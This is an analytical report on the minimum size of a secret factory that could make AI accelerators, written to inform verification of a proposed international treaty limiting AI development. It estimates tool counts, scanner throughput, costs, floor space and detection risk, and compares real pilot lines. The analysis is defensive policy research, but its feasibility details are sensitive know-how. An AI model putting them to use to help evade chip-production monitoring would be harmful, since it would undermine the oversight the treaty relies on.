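# The smallest secret factory that could make AI chips

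## What a secret AI chip factory would have to do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence systems far faster than an ordinary computer's processor. A small number of factories, called fabs (short for fabrication plants), make nearly all of them by building up layers of circuitry on thin discs of silicon. Because the chips are expensive, specialised and made in few places, several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on counting them. Inspectors would register existing chips, track new ones from the fab to the data centre and check how their owners use them.

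*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, one of the fuller drafts, would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people so thoroughly that it could destroy them. It is published on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A secret chip factory would undermine any such agreement by making chips that inspectors had not counted. How small the factory could be, and whether a small one could stay hidden long enough to matter, depends as much on manufacturing as on espionage.

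### From wafer to accelerator

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure crystalline silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li 2023), an explainer for the Dutch machine maker ASML, divides the work into deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. The first five steps are part of a loop. A deposition tool lays a thin film of insulating or conducting material over the whole wafer. Another machine spreads on resist, a coating that changes chemically under light. A lithography scanner projects a pattern through a mask (a plate that carries one layer of the circuit), a developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film wherever resist no longer covers it. An implanter fires charged atoms into the surface where the silicon itself has to conduct differently, the step Li calls ionization.

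Cleaning and measurement do not make Li's list, though they fill much of the time between the other steps. Baths and sprays strip off old resist and stray particles, polishing machines flatten the surface, and instruments check the thickness of each film, the width of the lines and how well each layer sits on the one below. Then the loop begins again. An advanced processor needs several dozen passes, the early ones for transistors and the later ones for the metal wiring that connects them, and a wafer typically spends something like three months in the plant. (So a new fab has nothing to show for its first quarter of operation even if every step works the first time, which does not happen.)

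When the wafer is finished, probes test each die, the small rectangle of silicon that will become one chip, and a saw cuts the dies apart. A simple chip then needs only a protective case and some electrical contacts. An AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which is more like another stage of manufacturing. The packaging line places the processor die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very fine wiring. Without fast memory close by, the processor would sit idle much of the time. The packaged chips are then tested again, mounted on boards, and installed in servers. HBM is made in a different kind of fab with a different process, so a secret plant that made only processor dies would still need to get memory and packaging from somewhere else.

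The company that designs a chip may not make it. ASML's *How microchips are made* distinguishes companies such as Intel, which design and make their own chips, from foundries such as TSMC, which make chips under contract, and "fabless" firms such as Nvidia, which only design them. Inspectors who wanted to watch Nvidia's chips being made would therefore have to go to TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan.

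### The units

A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month (wspm), the number of wafers that enter production each month. The chip plant database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives each plant's maximum capacity in wspm, regardless of chip type, die size or the share of chips that work. It converts all capacity to 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so a plant that starts 1,000 of the larger wafers a month is listed at 2,250 wspm. Wspm without a further label means 300 mm wafers.

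Yield, the share of dies that work, can be very low on a new process. This matters a great deal for a small plant, because losing half its dies means it has to start twice as many wafers as it would if every die worked.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The name no longer measures anything on the chip. In Intel's 22 nm process, for example, neighbouring transistor gates are 90 nm apart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. Lower numbers mean denser and more efficient chips within one maker's range, but the OECD calls feature size only "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a plant's chips are. The two commercial databases the OECD relies on can have different entries for the same building, with one recording a 40 nm fab and the other listing 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm.

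Imprecise node names can create loopholes in a treaty. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It counts a chip as advanced if it is made on a process at least as advanced as 28 nm, and it defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. Read literally, this excludes AI processors made on a 40 nm line, which would be slow and power-hungry but might still be useful in large numbers. This is probably an oversight, since the drafters say an annex would have to tighten the definition.

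Computing power is commonly measured against the Nvidia H100, a data-centre accelerator that cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100. The treaty draft sets it at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, sets it at 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The two definitions agree for the H100, which runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but a chip that gains no speed from 8-bit numbers counts for half as much on Epoch's scale as on the treaty's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e.

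### Why an agreement would watch chip production

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue against relying on searches for data centres alone to verify an agreement that limits AI. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several small data centres can replace a large one. They propose instead locating the chips at some starting date and monitoring them from then on. But a register of existing chips limits total computing power only if no new chips are made outside it, so verifiers have to monitor chip production as well.

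Under Article VI of the If Anyone Builds It draft, an international agency would monitor the plants that make AI chips, or might be making them, along with key inputs to production. It would track every new chip until the chip reached a declared data centre, and ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". Monitoring would run from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and cover memory as well as processor dies. AI chip production would stop at any plant the agency could not monitor. A plant that closed or changed its product would stay under oversight until the agency was satisfied. Article VIII would restrict research into better fabrication of AI chips, so the builders of a secret fab would also have to hide their process development or rely on what they knew before the treaty.

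The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but not for sales of the machines that make them. According to the If Anyone Builds It notes, this is because AI chips age within a few years while a fab can keep making them for many, and the drafters worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and lets the agreement's governing council cap the yearly output of AI chips. A cap would make a secret fab matter more, because its output would add to a smaller declared supply.

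The If Anyone Builds It notes argue that the AI chip supply chain would be easy to monitor and "hard to clandestinely replicate" because a few companies dominate it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processor dies in them, and it makes most AI chips on versions of its 5 nm process, which perhaps two or three plants support. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate HBM.

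The evidence that chip production is easy to monitor is much stronger than the evidence that it is hard to copy. The industry's concentration leaves few places to watch, but it doesn't show how small a copy could be, since an industry may also concentrate because very large plants make the cheapest chips. EUV isn't strictly necessary either. Older deep-ultraviolet scanners can make 7 nm-class chips through multiple patterning, which builds up one fine layer in several exposures or added process steps. Scher and colleagues caution that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. Scher and Thiergart write that "Covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult", but only in a short note in a table of mechanisms, and they leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

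Banning new AI chips would not remove the problem either. The If Anyone Builds It notes consider a ban as a fallback and point out that inspectors would still have to check that existing plants were not making AI chips. Under a ban, a secret fab would be the only source of new AI chips.

### Undeclared fabs and undeclared chips

An undeclared fab is one that a party to an agreement has not reported to the other parties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes this from hidden production at a fab that inspectors know about, where the operator might under-report what its machines produce or install machines it has not reported. To counter this hidden production, Baker proposes instruments on the production line, checks of the building against its declared layout, audits of purchases, and continuous monitoring of everything that enters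 or leaves the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that on-site inspectors could establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, and could take sample chips midway through production.

None of that helps until inspectors have found the plant. For undeclared fabs, Baker lists fewer methods: satellites and other national intelligence to spot construction, monitoring of what suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

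Nuclear safeguards had the same difficulty. As Baker recounts, the International Atomic Energy Agency's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. The agency has investigated sites in four states that turned out to be undeclared. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the agency was acting under exceptional United Nations powers after the Gulf War. The stronger system that followed has no known major failure, which is encouraging, though it could have missed a plant that is still undiscovered.

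The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty requires credible information and a majority vote of its executive council for a challenge inspection. The host country then has 24 hours to open the site, and no country has to accept more than twenty of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. The delay would matter little for a fab, because a production line can't be cleared out in a day. The limit could matter more in a country with many suspicious sites. According to the OECD, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together hold nearly 90 percent of the world's wafer capacity, so the states best able to build a secret fab also have the most ordinary fabs and suppliers. Outsiders don't have a complete list of those ordinary fabs. The OECD warns that commercial databases have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them, and that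 China's real capacity is probably higher than the OECD's estimates.

"Undeclared" is different from "unknown." A rival's intelligence service may know all about a plant that its owner never declared. That plant is still a violation, but it is no longer secret. A state might also put up a building in plain view and call it something else.

### Two floors and a ceiling

Whether a secret fab is worth building depends on three quantities, all of which can be put in wafer starts per month.

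The technical floor is the smallest plant that can run the process, which requires at least one of every kind of tool. The output floor is the smallest production that would make a difference, for instance by supporting a training run that the agreement forbids. It depends on yield, the computing power of each chip and how much computing power the agreement leaves everyone else. The detection ceiling is the largest plant likely to stay undetected long enough to deliver that output. That time includes construction and the months or years needed to get the process working, because the state starts leaving traces when it orders tools and pours concrete.

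A secret fab is viable only if both floors lie below the ceiling. If the technical floor is above it, other states will probably discover any working plant in time. If only the output floor is above it, a state could run a fab undetected, but the fab would make too few chips to matter. The ceiling is the least certain of the three, because it depends on how hard other states look as well as on the plant. A plant that runs for four years instead of one needs only about a quarter of the monthly output, but other states then have four years to find it.

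The minimum viable scale in this sense differs from the commercial minimum, which is the smallest size at which a fab can sell chips at a profit. BCG and SIA (2021), a consultancy and the American chip industry's trade association, estimated that fully self-sufficient regional supply chains would need $0.9–1.2 trillion more in upfront investment than the globally specialised industry, and would cost $45–125 billion more every year. Those sums cover the industry's whole range of chips, so they are of little use for estimating the price of one small plant. They do suggest that cost is a large part of the reason for the concentration behind Article VI. A government that wants a few thousand accelerators badly enough can ignore cost to a degree that no company could, paying for tools that stand idle most of the week and throwing away most of its dies.

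Commercial experience still helps estimate the technical floor. Engineers raise yield by running many wafers and studying what went wrong, so yield improves slowly at a plant that starts very few wafers, even with a large budget. A state can make up for poor yield by starting more wafers, but it then needs more tools, power and chemicals to make the same number of chips, which brings the factory closer to the detection ceiling.

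## The smallest complete set of tools

A fab that starts half as many wafers needs fewer copies of each machine, but it still needs every kind. Each wafer goes through the whole process, so the plant needs an etcher that handles one step in a thousand even if it runs a single box of wafers a month. As a plant shrinks, its tool count falls quickly at first, then levels off at about one tool of each kind. Cutting output further saves silicon, chemicals and electricity but hardly any equipment. The technical minimum is therefore set by the list of machines required, and the slowest machine on that list limits how many wafers the smallest plant can start.

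The computer models that engineers use to test factory schedules give some idea of how many kinds of tool a chip factory needs. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares several. A 300 mm model from SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, has 275 machines in 103 groups, one for each kind of tool. A larger model, SMT2020, has nearly four times as many machines (1,043) but only two more groups (105).

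*A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of SMT2020 in detail. One of the testbed's four builders is an Intel engineer, and the team wanted practitioners to find it realistic. The table shows its 11 areas. Availability is the share of time that a tool is neither broken nor under maintenance.

| Area | What the tools do | Kinds of tool | Tools | Availability |
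|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Coat, expose and develop the resist | 11 | 207 | 86.2% |
| Dry etch | Remove material with ionised gas | 21 | 366 | 88.5% |
| Wet etch | Strip and clean with liquids | 14 | 113 | 89.0% |
| Thin films | Deposit films, mainly metal | 11 | 89 | 85.3% |
| Dielectric | Deposit insulating films | 10 | 61 | 80.4% |
| Diffusion | Heat wafers in furnaces | 10 | 73 | 92.5% |
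| Implant | Fire charged atoms into the silicon | 9 | 36 | 79.6% |
| Planarization | Polish the surface flat | 6 | 33 | 80.0% |
| Defect inspection | Look for particles and flaws | 7 | 17 | 96.5% |
| Lithography measurement | Check line widths and alignment | 4 | 55 | 96.5% |
| Film measurement | Check films | 2 | 4 | 96.5% |
| Total | | 105 | 1,054 | |

The figure of 105 is uncertain. Hassoun and colleagues required the model to have more than 100 tool groups, because modern fabs do, so the total partly reflects their own specification. They also count separate chambers as tools in areas such as dry etch, where one machine can hold several, so the real list of machines would be shorter. Stöckermann and colleagues, most of whom work in the industry, describe an error in the other direction. In a real fab, some operations can run on only a few of the machines in a group, so machines of the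 same kind are not always interchangeable. *Towards a New Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun and Kalir, 2017) describes an older model with only 68 kinds of tool, but its products need little more than 200 steps each. About a hundred kinds of tool is a reasonable estimate for a modern process, though the true number could be well above or below that.

### What a 7 nm-class process adds

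Making an advanced processor takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. Hassoun and Kalir put modern processes at around a thousand operations, split about equally between the transistors and the metal wiring. The number of mask layers, the separate patterns that lithography has to print, grows with each generation. Semiconductor Engineering gives 40 to 50 for 28 nm and 60 for 14 nm and 10 nm, and it projected 80 to 85 for 7 nm before that process reached volume production. The longest route in the SMT2020 model has 632 steps and 44 mask layers, so it is closer to a 28 nm process than a 7 nm one.

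Much of the growth comes from multiple patterning. The best DUV scanners are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML's product page for one widely used model, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, gives a finest resolution of 38 nm. The fab has to build any finer pattern in stages. One way is to split the pattern between two masks, then expose and etch twice. Another is to print a set of lines, coat them with a thin film, etch the film back until it remains only on the sides of each line, and then remove the original lines. This leaves two narrow lines in place of each wide one. Doing this twice gives four lines, though the fab still has to cut them to length with further exposures.

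The second method needs fewer exposures but more of the other steps. An engineer at the software firm Coventor told Semiconductor Engineering that a fourfold version with three sets of cuts can take 60 operations for one layer. Wafers at 7 nm go through twice as many deposition, etching and cleaning passes as wafers at 16 nm or 14 nm. The method also requires atomic layer deposition, a slow technique that builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. A 7 nm-class plant without EUV therefore needs everything in the table, suitable atomic-layer tools, and more etching and cleaning capacity than the SMT2020 model would suggest. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes a large line of this kind at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which has never had EUV scanners.

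Making masks requires separate machines, including an electron-beam writer to draw the patterns. According to Semiconductor Engineering, drawing one mask takes about 30 hours on a traditional writer and 10 hours on a newer multi-beam one. At those rates, a set of 80 masks would occupy one traditional writer for about 100 days, or one multi-beam writer for about 33, before any inspection or repair. The plant needs the full set whether it makes fifty wafers or fifty thousand. A state could have an existing mask shop make the masks, but then people outside the fab would handle a complete set of patterns for an AI chip. Lithography without masks is also possible, but it is much slower so far and belongs with the unconventional small plants.

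### What one of each can produce

The monthly capacity of a group of identical tools is

capacity = *n* × *r* × *u* × *H* ÷ *p*

where *n* is the number of tools, *r* the wafers each processes per hour, *u* the share of the month in which it does productive work, *H* the hours in a month and *p* the number of passes each wafer makes through that group. A scanner that exposes 40 layers handles every wafer 40 times, so its capacity in finished wafers is a fortieth of its capacity in exposures. The capacity of the whole line is the lowest value that any group gives.

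If a line has one immersion scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and works productively for 60 percent of a 720-hour month, it makes 250 × 0.6 × 720 = 108,000 exposures a month. At 40 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 2,700 wafers.

The speed in that example is slightly low for a modern machine. ASML announced the NXT:1980Di in 2015 at 275 wafers an hour, according to EEJournal. By 2021 its newest immersion scanner had reached 295, according to Raaijmakers (2021), and the industry site SemiWiki mentions plans for 330. A state that could buy only older equipment might have to use slower scanners; those of 2010 processed 175 wafers an hour.

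The productive share is much harder to estimate. ASML's page gives an average uptime above 97 percent. In the SMT2020 model, lithography tools are available 86 percent of the time and busy for about 86 percent of those hours, which gives *u* = 0.74. But that model is of a large fab, where a scanner can run many boxes of wafers through the same layer before anyone changes the mask. With one scanner and few wafers, nearly every box might need a new mask. Each change takes 5 to 20 minutes in the model, while a box of 25 wafers takes about five and a half minutes to expose at 275 wafers an hour. Changing masks could therefore take as long as printing, or several times longer, which would reduce *u* to between 0.18 and 0.45. These values are pessimistic, since a small plant could hold boxes back and run several through the same layer together.

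The number of passes is also uncertain. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* gives ASML's count of 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion, far fewer than the 80 to 85 layers above. ASML probably counted only the fine layers, where EUV is an alternative. Commercial plants print their coarser layers on cheaper scanners, so the immersion scanner may need only about 34 passes per wafer in a line with other scanners, but it would need 80 if it had to print every layer.

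| Process | Exposures per wafer | *u* = 0.74 | *u* = 0.45 | *u* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 45 | 3,300 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 7 nm, fine layers only | 34 | 4,300 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| 7 nm, all layers | 80 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 450 |

The table gives wspm for one immersion scanner at 275 wafers an hour. Figures for real and hypothetical large fabs suggest that the lower entries are more realistic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Semiconductor Engineering an equipment list for a theoretical 50,000 wspm fab with 50 scanners, or 1,000 wspm per scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, which assesses a plan for very large AI chip factories, estimates 80 to 100 scanners for a 3 nm-class fab of 20,000 to 30,000 wspm, or roughly 300 wspm per scanner. A 3 nm process has more fine layers than a 7 nm one and uses slower EUV machines for some of them, so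 300 is probably too low for 7 nm. About 1,000 wspm looks right for a 7 nm-class line with a single immersion scanner, and 2,700 looks optimistic.

The Berkeley list also shows which machines would have spare capacity in a small plant. It includes 40 etching machines, 30 machines for chemical vapour deposition (growing a film from reactive gases), 10 high-current implanters and 8 medium-current ones. Each high-current implanter therefore serves 5,000 wspm, and would be idle four-fifths of the time in a plant that starts 1,000 wafers a month. Etching machines would have much less spare capacity, because each serves only 1,250 wspm. But the list counts all etching machines together, and a plant with one for each kind of etch would have more than one to share the work.

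If 1,000 wspm comes with the complete set, a plant for 100 wspm needs almost the same equipment. For an inspector this is useful, because a state that wants to make a few hundred wafers a month can't make its shopping list much shorter by settling for fifty. (It could still build a smaller store for chemicals and draw less power.)

### Where EUV makes a plant smaller, and where it doesn't

At this scale, EUV mostly wouldn't make a secret plant much smaller, even though by ASML's count it reduces the 34 immersion steps at 7 nm to nine.

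An EUV scanner prints only some of the layers. Intel's Mark Phillips told Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV exposure has to replace at least three immersion masks, plus other steps, to be worth its cost, and that Intel would keep using immersion wherever it could. EUV therefore adds a scanner to the list of tools without removing the immersion scanner, and it also requires its own masks and resists.

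EUV does reduce the work per wafer. Around 2016, ASML's EUV machines exposed 75 wafers an hour and were available 70 to 80 percent of the time. Even at that speed and with *u* = 0.6, one scanner making nine passes per wafer could handle 3,600 wspm, so it would not be the bottleneck. If the nine EUV exposures replaced 34 of the 80 immersion ones, the immersion scanner would have 46 left and the line's capacity would rise by about 70 percent. The line would also need less etching, deposition and cleaning. A chart of process steps by node from imec (2024), a Belgian chip research centre, also shows that finer lithography reduces multiple patterning. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could cut at least a month from the time a 7 nm wafer spends in the fab, though ASML has an interest in selling the machines.

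Those savings would let a plant of 20,000 wspm use fewer machines in almost every area. A plant of 500 wspm would save few machines or none, because it already has spare capacity in most areas. It would still get simpler processing and faster results, which could greatly help engineers struggling with yield. But each EUV scanner draws about ten times the power of an immersion scanner, according to imec. EUV affects which chips a state can make more than it affects how small the plant can be. McGuire says that China still cannot make 5 nm or more advanced chips without it.

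Moving back to 28 nm does more to simplify a small plant. Most layers need only one exposure, the mask set is half the size, and the same scanner can process nearly twice as many wafers. Some of the specialised deposition and etching for multiple patterning is also unnecessary. The plant would still need most of the tool families in the table, because making a 28 nm chip also involves depositing, etching, polishing and measuring films. The SMT2020 model, which has 105 kinds of tool, is for a process of about this complexity. The bigger drawback is that 28 nm chips do far less computing per wafer.

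### Living without spares

Commercial fabs avoid having only one tool of any type. The SMT2020 model has at least two tools in every group, which Hassoun and colleagues describe as customary. In some groups, including the ten least used, one tool could do all the work and the second is purely a spare.

If the plant in the same model had one tool of each kind and no spares, about 13 of its 105 tools would be out of action at any given moment, mostly for planned maintenance, based on the availability figures in the table. Hassoun and colleagues also assume that each tool runs for a week on average before it breaks down, or a dozen or so breakdowns a day across the plant. Those are modelling assumptions, and some of the "tools" are single chambers. But even if the true breakdown rate were several times lower, all the tools would rarely be working at once.

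This doesn't stop production altogether. Wafers wait in front of the broken machine, and if that machine normally has time to spare, it catches up after the repair. If the scanner is the bottleneck, it can't catch up, so a two-week wait for a part loses half a month's output. Waiting can also ruin wafers, because a freshly etched or cleaned surface can deteriorate in air. Fabs therefore limit the time between certain steps, and a breakdown at the wrong moment can push a whole box of wafers past its limit, since a small plant has no other machine to send it to.

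Having only one scanner does have an advantage, because wafers always return to the same machine, and a scanner aligns a new layer best with layers it printed itself. ASML's page gives an error of at most 1.6 nm on a single machine and 2.5 nm between matched machines. Large fabs have to work to send wafers back to the same scanner for critical layers, which Hassoun and Kalir call a major operational constraint.

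Wafers could also move faster. A wafer in a busy fab spends most of its time waiting. In the SMT2020 model, the 632-step product takes 28.7 days in a nearly empty fab but typically takes 2.63 times as long, or about 75 days, at full load. An underused line could get closer to the shorter time and give its engineers results in weeks instead of months. Breakdowns would reduce that advantage and might eliminate it.

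Keeping one spare of every tool would bring the total to around 210. A more economical plan would duplicate only the scanner and the least reliable machines, which in the model are used for implantation, insulating films and polishing, and keep spare parts for the others. The minimum for dependable production is somewhere between the single and the double set.

### Why companies build at twenty times the size

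According to Tom's Hardware, a leading-edge logic fab, or one phase of a larger site, typically has a capacity of about 20,000 wspm and costs $25–35 billion at the 2 nm generation. Investment analysts at Bernstein assume a standard fab of 50,000 wspm, which Tom's Hardware considers too high for leading-edge logic. There seems to be no published figure for minimum efficient scale, the size beyond which further growth barely lowers the cost per wafer, so the best available guide is the size companies choose. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) says that so few firms can operate profitably at the leading edge because of economies of scale, rising costs and the clustering of know-how.

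McGuire puts manufacturing equipment at 70 to 80 percent of an advanced fab's capital cost, or $17.5–28 billion for a phase costing $25–35 billion. Tom's Hardware lists 80 to 100 scanners for such a plant, hundreds each of etching, deposition and resist-processing tools, over 100 measuring tools and hundreds of others, so a cautious estimate of the total is about a thousand. The average tool then costs $17–28 million, and one each of 105 kinds would cost about $2–3 billion. This rough estimate is based on a plant full of EUV scanners, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so a 7 nm line that uses only DUV should cost less. The estimate excludes the building, the clean air and the supplies of gas and pure water.

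On those assumptions, a 1,000 wspm line needs about twice as much tool spending per wafer of monthly capacity as the 20,000 wspm phase, or about four times as much with a spare of every tool. At 100 wspm, the single set costs about twenty times as much per wafer as the 20,000 wspm phase. But its total cost is still several times smaller than China's subsidies to its chip industry, which Khan put at $15 billion a year in 2021.

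Running costs follow a similar pattern. The use of silicon and chemicals rises and falls with output. So does part of the workforce, but even a small plant needs people with every skill, just as it needs every kind of machine. TSMC's first Arizona phase employs about 3,000 people for 20,000 wspm. In proportion, a 1,000 wspm plant would have 150 employees, or fewer than one and a half for each kind of tool, to cover days, nights and weekends. It would need more people than that or have to stop at night.

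### What a state could leave out

A state that ignores profit could leave out most of what makes a commercial fab big, including the duplicate tools that raise output and many of those kept in case another breaks down. It could also have people move the wafers instead of an automatic transport system, which in a large fab can have ten kilometres of overhead rail and several hundred vehicles. The older fab model in Hassoun and Kalir, based on plants of the 1990s, has 83 operators to load machines and carry wafers for an output of 4,000 wafers a week. A plant that makes only one chip design also doesn't need the flexibility that commercial fabs need to serve many customers.

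Running slowly could also shorten the list of tools a little. A large fab often dedicates a machine to one or two steps for efficiency, but a slow plant could clean and readjust the same machine for several. Some machines can do different jobs because they carry different chambers on one frame. It is uncertain how many jobs one machine could take on, since some materials contaminate any chamber they enter, and every readjustment risks a drift in the process. Cutting measuring tools would probably be a mistake, because a new plant with poor yield has to find out what is going wrong.

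A shorter list still leaves the state dependent on a few suppliers. McGuire reports that five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. He estimates that a Chinese fab with only Chinese tools could probably manage no better than 90 nm. He was arguing for tighter export controls, and Chinese toolmakers are improving, so the gap may be closing faster than his testimony implies. He also says that China likely could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing. If he is right, a secret plant with a complete set of tools would still need outside servicing to run for years, especially if it relied on a single scanner, and servicing visits leave traces just as tool purchases do.

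Developing the manufacturing process also takes nearly as much work for a small factory as for a large one. According to Tom's Hardware, a new leading-edge process takes five years or more to develop. A company can license a transistor design, as the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus did from IBM, but its engineers still have to make hundreds of interdependent steps work together on their own machines. Moving the finished process to another plant takes another long round of adjustment. A state with a working 7 nm-class line would start far ahead, because it could copy its own recipes and transfer its own engineers. Any other state would have to get the steps working together in a development fab, which needs a complete set of tools before it can finish its first wafer.

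## Research and pilot lines that make advanced chips

Several organisations already run advanced chipmaking tools on a small scale, mostly to develop processes for much larger fabs. The equipment and floor space of these research and pilot lines support the idea that a small secret fab would work. Their chips support it much less, because the advanced devices they make are mostly transistors, test structures and prototypes, and the lines get a lot of outside help.

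### Five small lines

The Belgian research centre imec develops processes with chipmakers and toolmakers from around the world. According to imec's *Infrastructure*, its cleanroom for 300 mm wafers covers 8,000 m² and holds equipment from all the leading makers. In February 2026, imec opened another 2,000 m² for NanoIC, a pilot line for processes beyond 2 nm that the European Union helps fund (imec 2026). imec wants NanoIC's standard processes to reach levels 3 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where level 3 is a laboratory proof of concept and level 9 is a product in normal use.

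NY Creates, a state-backed non-profit, runs the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, where companies and universities share cleanrooms. NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists a capacity of more than 10,000 complete wafers a year. The tools can develop processes at 7–5 nm, but NY Creates offers to make customer designs at 65 nm. Sources differ on the floor area. NY Creates lists 100,000 square feet of cleanroom (about 9,300 m²), while *Advanced Electronics and Manufacturing 2024* (2024), a brochure from the Center for Economic Growth, a regional development group, lists 140,000 square feet (about 13,000 m²) and 300 sets of tools. NY Creates' *Q1 Update 2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists more than 850 employees, 3,000 people on the site from industry, government and universities, and $25 billion in assets and operations over more than twenty years.

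CEA-Leti, a French research institute in Grenoble, coordinates the FAMES pilot line. CEA-Leti's *A new era for European semiconductors begins in Grenoble* (2026) describes a new 2,000 m² cleanroom, which brings the institute's total to 14,000 m². The new room will hold more than 80 tools for 300 mm wafers (Evertiq, 2026). Van Gerven's *Multi-tech semiconductor pilot line launched in France* (2024) puts the cost of FAMES at €830 million. The line's main goal is to develop a 10 nm and then a 7 nm version of FD-SOI, a process that builds transistors on a buried insulating layer to reduce current leakage.

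The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus is building a commercial fab called IIM-1 in Hokkaido and currently runs it as a pilot line. Construction began in September 2023, the first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024, and the line was running prototype wafers by July 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1*. Tom's Hardware gives a planned capacity of 6,000 wafer starts per month at first and 25,000 later, and says that 2 nm production needs more than 200 tools. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) reported that Japan's government has approved $15 billion in research and development support.

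The Microelectronics Laboratory at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which makes custom circuits for the US government, is much smaller and uses older technology. It has a 90 nm process, more than 100 process tools and 18,000 square feet (about 1,700 m²) of cleanroom, according to a brochure from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023). Five of the tools are for lithography. The line runs day and night but closes at weekends.

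The table compares the five lines. A dash marks a gap, where the sources give no figure.

| | imec | Albany | CEA-Leti | Rapidus IIM-1 | Lincoln Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Beyond 2 nm, in development | 7–5 nm in development; 65 nm for customers | 10 nm and 7 nm FD-SOI, as a goal | 2 nm, in development | 90 nm FD-SOI |
| Wafer size | 300 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm | 200 mm |
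| Cleanroom | 10,000 m² for 300 mm wafers | 9,300 or 13,000 m² | 14,000 m² in all | — | 1,700 m² |
| Tools | — | 300 | Over 80 in the new room | Over 200 needed | Over 100 |
| Wafer starts per month | — | 830 complete wafers | — | — (6,000 planned) | — |
| Staff | — | Over 850; 3,000 on site | — | — | — |
| Cost | — | $25 billion over 20 years, with operations | €830 million for FAMES | $15 billion in state support | — |
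| Groundbreaking to first working transistors | — | — | — | 22 months | — |
| Latest status in 2026 | New cleanroom opened in February | New EUV scanner exposed its first wafers in November | New cleanroom opened in January | Reportedly behind on memory cells in November | — |
| Sources | imec | NY Creates, Center for Economic Growth | CEA-Leti, Evertiq, van Gerven | ServeTheHome, Tom's Hardware, Khaleej Times | MIT Lincoln Laboratory |

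Public money supports all five lines, but the wafer output row is almost empty. An imec brochure mentions runs of fewer than 1,000 wafers a year, but for "microdevices", not advanced processors. An inspector shouldn't expect to find a suspected plant's output in public records when outsiders can't easily learn the output of even a laboratory that gives tours to foreign delegations.

Lincoln Laboratory has about a hundred tools, which roughly matches the estimate of about a hundred kinds of tool for a complete process, although its own process is much simpler than a 7 nm one. Rapidus needs over 200 tools, and Albany has 300. None of these lines makes advanced devices with close to just one tool of each kind, so the practical minimum for a 7 nm-class plant may be nearer 200 or 300 tools.

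These lines also give a rough idea of the floor space needed. Lincoln Laboratory has at most 17 m² of cleanroom per tool, CEA-Leti's new room at most 25 m², and Albany 31 or 43 m², depending on which reported floor area is right. At those densities, one each of 105 kinds of tool would take up 1,800 to 4,500 m². A commercial fab is far bigger. GlobalFoundries' Fab 8, for example, has about 42,000 m² (450,000 square feet) of cleanroom.

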